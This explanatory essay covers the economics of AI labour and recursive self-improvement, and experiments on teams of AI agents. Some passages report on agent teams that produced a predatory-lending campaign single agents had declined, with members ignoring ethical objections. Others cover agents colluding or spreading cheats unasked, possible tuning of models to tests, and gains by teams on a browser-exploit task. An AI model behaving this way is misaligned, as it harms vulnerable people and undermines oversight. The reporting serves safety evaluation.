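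Y is output, L is AI labour and K is the fixed input, such as laboratories or factories. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to laboratories, organisations will use about σ per cent more labour per laboratory. At σ = 0 they cannot change the mix, as with lorries that each need exactly one driver. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the main equation is undefined, but the equation approaches Y = √(K × L) as σ approaches 1.

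To see the effect of copying, keep K at 1 and raise L.

| AI labour (L) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

With 10,000 times as much labour, output almost doubles, rises a hundredfold or rises about 2,550-fold, depending only on σ. When σ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L). As L grows, 0.5/L approaches zero, so Y approaches but never reaches 2. Every value of σ below 1 implies a ceiling, although it may be very high. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original output, and 10,000 times as much labour would raise output to about 32 times its original level.

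The middle column gives the same results as N^λ with λ = 0.5, so measurements of λ need careful interpretation. If a group of agents gets ten times as much done with a hundred times as many members, it may be losing time to duplicated work or to waiting for the same chips. Better coordination helps with duplication, but only more chips, or less wasteful use of them, will shorten the wait.

### Why past data may not reveal σ

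The second row of the table shows much of the difficulty. When labour rises by 10 per cent, output differs across the three columns by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Even when labour doubles, output rises by between 33 and 46 per cent. Economists estimate σ from changes of roughly this size, and many other things change over the years needed to observe them. Their data could easily fit both an economy in which unlimited AI labour would double output and one in which it would multiply output by thousands.

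The same problem arises in an estimate of the gains from using language models by the economics blog tecunningham (2025). Hulten's theorem lets a researcher estimate the effect of a productivity gain on the whole economy from the share of the economy it affects, without knowing σ, but only when the gain is small. When AI cuts the time for a task by 80 per cent, the researcher has to assume a value for σ. The blog assumes 1, which means that people keep dividing their time among tasks in the same proportions.

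Past values of σ may also be wrong for AI, because they describe human workers and the machines built for them. A laboratory that receives a thousand AI analysts this month still has the same microscopes, so σ is low at first. Over ten years, its owners could redesign the laboratory around abundant analysis, replacing some experiments with simulations and choosing the rest more carefully, and σ would be higher. How much higher depends on how far analysis can replace experiments, which is unknown because analysis has never been abundant enough to test it.

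### The case for a century of progress in a decade

The most developed argument for very fast growth is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. This is because running a model of that level becomes about 10 times cheaper each year, and developers have about 2.5 times as much hardware to run it on. The tenfold figure rests partly on prices. A customer paid $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 could use a better model for about $0.04.

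While AI systems contribute little to research, the 25-fold yearly growth in their effort has almost no effect on the total. Once they contribute as much as all human researchers, it accounts for nearly all of the total's growth. If each side contributes 1 unit of effort at that moment, a year later people contribute 1.04 and AI systems 25, so the total has grown 13-fold. The paper considers 25-fold an underestimate, because developers could use their gains to run smarter systems instead of more of them. It concludes that a century of technological progress would probably fit into less than ten years. At that speed, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

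A low λ alone does not refute this argument. For progress to run at ten times its normal speed, research effort must be 100 times the human level if λ is 0.5, and about 27 times if it is 0.7. With 25-fold growth every year, AI systems would reach the first level about 17 months after matching human researchers, and the second after about a year. At λ = 0.2 it would still take less than four years. This calculation ignores how discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Even so, sceptics have to argue that the growth will stop, that a ceiling like Trammell's will take effect, that discoveries get harder very quickly, or that some other input will hold progress back.

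*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects growth in effective training compute to slow somewhat, from at least tenfold a year when it was written to about fivefold a year over the following decade. The fivefold rate combines better methods with larger training runs, the largest of which it estimates can grow by another factor of 10,000 before they meet limits on electricity and other inputs.

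The paper also predicts that an explosive expansion of industry will follow. In the bottleneck model, this would let output pass the ceiling, which applies only while K is fixed. If laboratories, factories and AI labour all increase 10,000-fold, output increases 10,000-fold at every value of σ. The dispute is then about how quickly factories can produce more factories. Trammell's example shows why the first rounds might be slow, although he allows that better robots might later rebuild a factory much faster than anyone can today.

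### Experiments, buildings and customers

The case for slower growth rests on the limits that each of these inputs imposes. For example, a trial that follows patients for two years can't be finished sooner, no matter who designs it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes part of this point, predicting the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much less in high-energy physics or drug development. If progress in medicine or energy needs both fast and slow kinds of work, the slow work will limit overall progress once the fast work is far enough ahead.

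Products must also find users. Robin Hanson gives an example in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias. A country that trained its whole population in mathematics and tried to live by selling mathematical advice would not get rich, because the world buys very little of it. Hanson sees AI making large gains in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and little progress in most other jobs. He therefore doubts that even accelerating gains in those two fields would change society much in the near term. His argument would be much weaker if skill in mathematics and coding carried over to other work, and Hanson recognises that this is the real disagreement. He suspects that the cleverest people have brains that are better at applying many particular methods, and that there is no small set of general tricks that an AI system could learn from mathematics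 and use everywhere.

Observers also disagree about why AI has affected the economy only gradually so far. The blog Noahpinion describes one explanation based on governance and other frictions, and another, from the AI researcher François Chollet, that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. Forecasts depend on which is right, because a government could remove some frictions by changing its rules, allowing the delayed growth to arrive, but new rules would make little difference if the cause is diminishing returns.

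### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI research might be an exception to all this, because it takes place mostly on computers and its product is more and better researchers. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. A small extension of the first model shows what it would require. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how many copies the same hardware can run, and let β (beta) describe how fast improvements get harder to find. Then

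yearly growth rate of S = c × N^λ ÷ S^β

where c is a constant. While humans do the research, N depends on hiring. Once copies do it on a fixed stock of hardware, every doubling of S also doubles N, so N can be replaced by S and the growth rate becomes c × S^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

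Forecasters can estimate the ratio of λ to β from history. In a period of steady growth, the increase in research effort just offsets the increase in difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, the ratio would be 2 and the loop would sustain itself. If the two rates were reversed, the ratio would be 0.5 and the loop would die out. In Trammell's model, a ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the ceiling on parallel work may rise too slowly.

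Ord's estimate of λ therefore cannot settle the question without a value for β. Ord wrote that he had hoped for a lower λ, and Clark takes the result to mean that groups of agents make an intelligence explosion more likely. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought also says the evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but treats the fixed supply of computation and the time training takes as serious obstacles.

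Naam reaches the opposite conclusion. He tentatively calculates that the loop is five to ten times weaker than it would need to be. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He also questions the form of the equation. He interprets the tests as showing that adding agents improves results on hard problems roughly logarithmically or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount as the last one, or less. If he is right, no value of λ fits for long, and progress would eventually slow for any β above zero.

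Ord and Naam may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A group could solve problems much faster than one agent, yet solve few that the agent could not eventually solve alone. Faster groups will therefore help AI research a lot if it mostly consists of running many experiments and keeping what works, but much less if it depends on occasional new ideas, as Naam believes.

METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic offers direct evidence from inside a developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that progress was measured at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

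According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no major bottleneck for the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review and had no confidence in that conclusion. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

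Responses to the finding differ widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Hanson notes that others see a one-time jump, or a result of developers tuning their models to the tests. A single doubling is compatible with either view, because AI assistance could double the speed of research without increasing it further. The equation predicts continued acceleration only if λ exceeds β. To tell the difference, METR would have to measure whether the rate keeps rising as the models improve.

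### More code, few more releases

Software development offers a way to check these models outside the AI companies, because programmers adopted AI early and their work passes through several stages. *Writing Code versus Shipping Code* (Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, 2026) compares successive generations of AI coding tools. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent. Releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

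In other words, up to 2.8 times as much activity went with 1.3 times as many releases. This is expected if writing code is only one input to a finished program. Someone also has to decide what the program should do, review the changes, fix what breaks and take responsibility for publishing it. If the other inputs stayed fixed and the bottleneck model applied with its equal weights, the two figures would imply that σ is about 0.3. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only about 35 per cent.

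That last figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. 180 per cent is the top of a range, the equal weights were chosen for convenience, and teams had little time to reorganise around the new tools. AI systems may also take over reviewing and testing, which would let developers copy an input that is now fixed. The result is better evidence about the first years of a new tool than about a workforce of human-level copies that could do every stage of the job. It is also consistent with the gap at Anthropic between a 45-fold rise in code per engineer and a doubling in the pace of progress.

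Part of the gap may come from the kind of work people take on once AI makes it quick. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that nobody would have done without AI because it took too long, but that people now do in large quantities. Suppose a chart of a team's daily progress used to take ten hours to program and now takes five minutes, and an employee makes a hundred of them. The calculated time savings are nearly a thousand hours, but the employee would never have spent that long on charts, and the charts may be worth very little. Measuring AI's contribution by the quantity of work, or by the hours a person would have needed to do it, would therefore overstate it, possibly by a very large factor.

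Hanson also notes that the total pay of programmers has not noticeably risen, and argues that economists would expect it to rise if AI had made programmers much more productive. That expectation depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If they want only a little more, a large productivity gain could leave total pay unchanged or even reduce it, so flat pay is weaker evidence against such a gain than the small rise in releases is.

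## Experiments on the number of agents in a team

Researchers can also measure what extra copies add by giving the same task to one agent and to teams of different sizes. These experiments can show whether a larger team can do things that one agent can't, or only does the same things faster. If the team is only faster, a developer could learn what a hundred agents can do in a day by letting one agent work for much longer. If the team can do things that one agent never could, testing a single agent would miss them.

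### What the comparison holds equal

Ten agents working for an hour use about ten times as much computation as one agent, and that alone may explain a better result. A fairer test gives the single agent ten hours, or compares the team with the best result from ten agents that cannot communicate. Researchers call the second method best-of-N sampling. It is hard to beat because only one of the ten attempts has to go well, but it needs a reliable way to score the results.

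| What the team competes against | What is equal | What it means if the team wins |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for the same time | Elapsed time | The extra agents helped, perhaps only by adding computation |
| One agent for N times as long | Total computation | Extra agents were worth more than extra time |
| N separate agents, keeping the best result | Time and, roughly, computation | Communication helped |
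| A more capable model at the same price | Money | A team of cheap agents can replace an expensive one |

Whether coordination appears to help can depend on whether the comparison accounts for the tokens used and the code searched. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents that coordinated found more software vulnerabilities than agents working separately. According to a summary in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), the coordinating agents also used more tokens and searched more of the code. Within the area that both groups searched, the two groups used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

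### Faster results from larger teams

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, describes the controlled test with the largest teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, says that Anthropic varied the team from one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. The biggest improvement came between one and 10 agents, according to Understanding AI. After two hours, teams of 100 scored far higher than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

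So on those tasks, the agents beyond the first ten mostly saved time. How much computation they wasted depends on when the smaller teams caught up. A hundred agents use 200 agent-hours in two hours. Ten agents would have used the same amount if they needed 20 hours to catch up, but only 60 agent-hours if they needed six.

Other tests suggest the same. In a search for unusual quantum states, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a best score of 10.56 for 18 agents in two hours and 10.76 for 48 agents in one hour. Each score comes from a single run, and another run with 18 agents reached only 4.39. The company behind Kimi K2.5 claims that its model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish 4.5 times faster than by working through the steps in order. If all 100 were running, each added, on average, less than a twentieth of the speed of one agent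 working alone.

A team can also be slower than a single agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested a lead agent with four or five helpers on ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks. The team got better results than one agent did alone, but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead had to wait for its helpers. When the lead did not have to wait, it often acted on partial results or ended the task before the helpers had finished.

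Much of the lost time goes on communication. *Avalon-M1* finds that as groups of agents grow, they produce less code per agent and more public messages per agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in a set of app-building tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in a team of about eight. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes, for example, an informal test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in the game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing someone to spread a single piece of fertiliser.

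### A game that only teams finished

Park and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, report the clearest case of a team doing something that one agent did not. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, goal and controls by trial and error. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent may take only a limited number of actions per level. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, 64 times alone and 20 times in each size of team. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. Their members wrote findings in a shared log, and the researchers told them to start with different approaches and to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better.

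Teams of five finished 8.0 per cent of games, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. Matching a team of five would have taken 33 separate agents, and matching a team of three would have taken 13, so the advantage grew with team size. However, only four of the 25 games were ever completed. The lone agent failed to finish one of these, LP85, in all 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it 65 per cent of the time.

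A lone agent's 64 failures to finish LP85 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6 per cent. At that rate, at least one of five separate agents would finish the game only about a fifth of the time, so extra attempts alone can't explain the team's result. A lone agent also did not match the team when the researchers gave it as many actions as all five had together. It cleared any given level of LP85 in at most 10 per cent of its attempts.

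Sharing nearly doubled token use compared with the same number of separate agents, although 33 separate agents would have used about five times as many tokens as a team of five. When little computation was available, separate agents did better than teams. Five agents that had to split the number of actions normally given to one agent did worse than a single agent with the full number, because none of the five could explore for long enough.

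The team did something new only in comparison with a single session, because one computer could run the five agents in turns, a few steps at a time, and reach the same result more slowly. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) observe in *SwarmResearch* that coding agents that work alone for a long time tend to settle on one approach and then make small changes to it. They suspect that the harness is part of the cause, because it lets everything accumulate in one session. If they are right, better software for single agents could remove some of the advantage of teams.

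### How shared progress adds up

A team can gain a great deal even if none of its members becomes more skilful. Suppose that a task has three steps. One agent would need 2, 8 and 3 hours for them, and another would need 7, 1 and 6. Working separately, the faster agent finishes after 13 hours. If each passes on every step it completes, the pair needs only 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 hours. In the general form that Park and colleagues give,

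time for separate agents = the smallest, over all agents, of (the sum of an agent's times for all steps)

time for a team = the sum, over all steps, of (the smallest time any agent needs for that step)

The team's time can never be longer, provided that sharing costs nothing and the agents can tell when a step is complete.

Under a deadline, this extra speed can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step takes an agent an hour on average but varies at random, and the deadline is five hours. In the model, the chance of finishing in time is about 3 per cent for one agent, about 15 per cent for the best of five separate agents, and more than 99.9 per cent for a team of five. Anyone who saw only the results would think the team could do something its members could not, although any member would finish eventually. Extra speed may explain part of the result on LP85, because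 the game limited each agent's actions.

Park and colleagues also followed how agents built on one another's work. One task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Sixty lone agents and 20 teams of three had three hours each, so the total working time was equal. The best lone agent scored 0.883 and the best team 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894. In that team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most neighbours, but its program was too slow to be useful. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the written description and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third made the program also favour positions touching the rectangle's walls.

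On another task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked as a team for 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The separate agents were ahead for roughly the first hour, so a short test would have favoured them.

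### Many small teams or one large one

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 agents sharing notes did better in ten teams of ten than in one large team. The researchers set 12 tasks, from writing formal proofs to exploiting a flaw in a web browser, and gave each agent 12 hours. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and each team had a forum where its members could post notes. The ten teams did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

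The explanation is partly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task in the study, one agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are then:

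100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 82

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92

A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on its average score and can't benefit from a lucky run. On all four tasks, the average score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Members copied one another's best solution, in one case within ten minutes, which helps a small team but leaves a large one with few different ideas. But the researchers ran each large team size only one to five times, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts. A better forum might have changed the team size at which scores peaked.

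Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with giving one agent more time. On the same machine-learning task, extending a single agent's session from six to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used as much total computation as the 12-hour agent and scored 5.4 points more than the single agent did in six hours.

When Wang and colleagues held spending equal, teams of the small Qwen model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, on four of eight tasks. They based Qwen's cost on the hardware and GPT-5.6 Sol's on OpenAI's token prices, so the comparison is relevant to customers but does not show that the teams used less computation.

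The browser task is the most relevant to safety testing. On a 16-step scale of progress towards a complete attack, single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do.

### Dividing the work

In all these successes, every agent worked on the whole problem. Many systems instead give each agent part of the problem, and their results vary far more. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the tools, instructions and total computation the same. Teams' performance ranged from 70.0 per cent worse than a single agent's to 80.8 per cent better.

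Teams did best at financial analysis, where different agents can study sales, costs and the market at the same time. They did worst at planning how to make objects in Minecraft, where every kind of team did at least 39 per cent worse than one agent. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* explains that each action in this task changes the materials left for the next one, so an agent that takes over has to know exactly what the others have done.

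Agents lose information each time they hand work over, because they have to condense a long record into a short message. To test how much this matters, a Stanford study used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare one agent with five kinds of team on multi-step reasoning questions, with equal computation. The single agent was almost always the best or as good as the best, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the researchers had severely corrupted the text, because dividing it made the noise easier to filter out. A single agent can also lose information in a long session, even when the text is clean, because models tend to overlook material in the middle.

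Dividing a task among several agents when the task does not need it may not improve results, even if the team has much more computation than a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. The team had two to three times as much computation, but both completed 73.9 per cent of the tasks.

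When the parts of a task affect one another, each agent needs to know what the others intend. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents planned routes for robots that had to avoid each other. A team whose agents corrected their routes to account for one another reached the required quality in all 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20 for a single agent, and took about the same time. Without these corrections, a team produced no safe plan in ten runs.

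Evidence on whether a manager helps a team is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked in isolation, compared with 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that handed out tasks and collected reports, the team did worse than separate agents on all three tasks they report. This may be because an automatic scorer already caught errors in Wang and colleagues' tasks, so the manager mainly slowed the workers, who had to wait for it and could not hear from each other.

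### Knowing which result is better

Sharing works well when agents can check a result before they build on it. The packing and digit-recognition tasks gave agents a score whenever they asked for one. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, runs its official check only at the end. On these tasks, Park and colleagues found that two Sonnet 4.6 agents working together succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for one agent and 62.4 per cent for the better of two separate agents. The last figure slightly favours the separate agents, because it relies on the official check to pick the better result, and someone with a real task would often have no such check.

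Without a score, agents have to judge one another's claims, and they tend to compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found that teams did worse than their most capable member, even when told who the expert was. The members settled somewhere between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) notes that much of the measured benefit of debate comes from choosing among the agents' initial answers, and that further rounds can silence a correct minority.

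Compromise does less harm when there is no single right answer. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher for creativity. If the scores were normally distributed, the average AI idea would beat about 93 per cent of the human ones. The AI teams' ideas were more novel and about equally useful. Both kinds of team did better when their conversations ranged widely. AI teams also beat single agents. The comparison with people did not hold computation, time or money equal. It shows that AI teams can produce original ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a larger team would produce better ones.

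### Training agents to work together

Some of the disappointing results may be due to models not having been trained to work together. Noam Brown said in 2025 that nobody had got AI agents to cooperate very well. Understanding AI reports that he explained why in September 2026. OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The company now trains models alongside other agents some of the time, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue a shared objective. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train" and credits the eventual success mainly to more general and more powerful models. The four models in the Stanford study all date from 2025, so its results may not hold for models with this training.

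Instructions can matter as much as training. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four agents improving a language model. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but wrote each other no notes. Then the operator told them that the team's final result was what counted, and they began sharing freely. Late in the project, 28 of 32 saved versions of the model built on training by all four agents. An evaluator who stopped after 15 hours would have concluded that the agents did not cooperate.

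The software that connects the agents also makes a large difference. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Flash agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. One agent answered 56.2 per cent of the questions. Two agents answered 59.0 per cent in a simple arrangement that divided the search and merged the results, and 71.2 per cent when a specially trained model summarised each agent's progress for the other. The pairs had twice the single agent's budget, so only the comparison between pairs is fair. Teamwork may account for only part of the gain from the summaries, because they also kept each agent's session short, which might help an agent working alone.

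### Work that a single agent would refuse

A team may also do something that a single agent can do but declines to. Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave 12 simulated business and software tasks to single agents and to teams whose members had separate roles. Infobae reports that the teams scored higher on the commercial goal and lower on ethics in every task. In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from new loans. The single agent recognised that the most profitable plan was predatory lending and proposed a financial-health programme instead, scoring 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas, scoring 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

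The agents in the team needed no new skills for this. Each concentrated on its own part, such as the financial projections, and agents that paid no attention to ethics ignored emails from those that raised it. So even if a single agent refuses a harmful request in a test, a team may still carry it out. The gap between single agents and teams was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

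### From one model and task to the next

A stronger model can change the result even when the task stays the same. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3, so a single agent running one of them can probably finish the game that Sonnet 4.6 could finish only in a team. Of the 25 games, 21 were too hard even for the Sonnet 4.6 teams. Each model therefore has a range of tasks that a team can do and a lone agent cannot, and this range moves towards harder tasks as models improve. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as teams added little on tasks that had become easy but still added a lot on hard ones.

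Kim and colleagues estimated the upper end of this range, finding that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. That threshold may not hold for other models, tasks or team structures. They also tried to predict performance from features such as the number of tools and the amount of communication. Their formula explained only 37 per cent of the variation in cases that were not used to fit it, although it identified the best team structure 87 per cent of the time. Advice about how to organise a team may therefore carry over to new tasks better than estimates of how much the team will gain.

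Predictions about team size are even less reliable. When teams grew from 64 to 100 agents, those made up of Qwen agents got worse, while those made up of Opus 5.5 agents improved slightly. A curve fitted to either model's results would give the wrong prediction for the other. Developers already run groups of thousands of agents. OpenAI gave the Navier-Stokes problem to 10,000 agents and did not try smaller groups because such runs cost too much.

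## Experiments on coordination that nobody asked for

The researchers in those experiments wanted their agents to work together and measured how well they did. Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. They may settle on a common choice, keep prices high or pass on a way to cheat. A developer that measures only how well a team performs its task could miss this.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

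In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents a choice with no right answer. Half the agents started with one option and half with the other. A program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it supported. The prompt called the others "friends" but did not ask for agreement or offer a reward, and the agent had no memory of earlier turns. The program repeated this until all the agents agreed or each had had about ten turns.

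The options were single letters because models are strongly biased toward some words over others. If the options were "yes" and "no", most agents would choose "yes" whatever the others did. The program also swapped the two letters at random, so a slight bias toward one letter could not decide the outcome.

In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimous agreement in all 20 simulations, while agents running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

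To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model follows the majority. Let m be the first option's lead, which is the number of agents that support it minus the number that support the other, divided by the size of the group. The lead is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. The chance that an agent picks the first option is then close to

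P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β (beta, unrelated to the β in the economic models) is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent might as well toss a coin, and the higher β is, the more reliably it joins the larger side.

| Share of agents supporting an option | Chance that the next agent picks it, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
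| 60% | 60% | 69% | 80% |
| 90% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 100% | 88% | 98% | 99.9% |

At β = 1, a majority of 90 per cent attracts only 83 per cent of the next choices, so it shrinks. At β = 2, a majority of 60 per cent attracts 69 per cent and grows until about 98 per cent of the group agree. Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others and a high β corresponds to a low temperature. A hot magnet loses its magnetism because heat keeps knocking the atoms out of line, and agents with β below 1 fail to agree for the same mathematical reason.

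De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model the team tested follows this law. An earlier version of the paper describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception, which sometimes went against a small majority.

### The largest group that can agree

Complete agreement is harder in a large group because a single dissenter is enough to prevent it. When nearly everyone supports one option, each agent still picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2β). If all N agents take one turn, the expected number of dissenters is N × e^(−2β), which is less than one only if

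β > ½ ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by a longer route, from the size of the random fluctuations around the majority. A group of 30 needs a β of about 1.7, a group of 80 about 2.2 and a group of 1,000 about 3.5.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Groups can agree only up to the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so the researchers found no limit for it. Beyond the limit, the time to reach agreement grows exponentially with group size, so in practice the group never agrees. It is not clear why β falls. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks at every list length, which suggests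 that miscounting long lists is not the cause.

These limits are very sensitive to β. If β did not depend on group size, doubling it would square the limit, from 30 agents to 900. At 1,000 agents, a 10 per cent error in β would roughly double or halve the estimated limit. The researchers timed only one run of GPT-4 Turbo at that size.

The paper compares the limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 300 stable relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain. It concludes that some models can coordinate on a larger scale than people can without rules and institutions. Dunbar's number describes relationships, though. A thousand people might well have agreed too if they had chosen between k and z after reading a list of everyone else's choices, but the study did not test this.

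The agents also had no right answer to find, no memory and no work to divide. De Marzo says only that "a basic ingredient is in place" for cooperation on complex tasks. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test could usually coordinate in larger groups, but all ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so none of these limits on group size was measured on a model that companies deploy in late 2026.

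### Shared habits that no member started with

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which no agent sees what the whole group is doing. Agents meet in random pairs, and each names one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers used pairs of words that tend to reveal bias, such as "man" and "woman".

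Almost every group ended up using a single word, although the scoring rewarded agents only for agreeing with their partner in each meeting. An agent's initial preference poorly predicted which word won. For "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same slight tendency, yet groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his". Before its first meeting, a Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Smaller groups did not show this reversal.

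Chance mattered less in larger groups, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A developer testing groups of 100 could therefore see them choose either word and conclude that the outcome was random, even though much larger groups would choose the same word every time.

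Flint and colleagues simulated groups as large as 10,000 agents instead of running them live. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers at most five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories, so they measured how likely each model was to say each word after every history. They then used these probabilities to simulate the large groups. The simulations agreed closely with runs of live agents.

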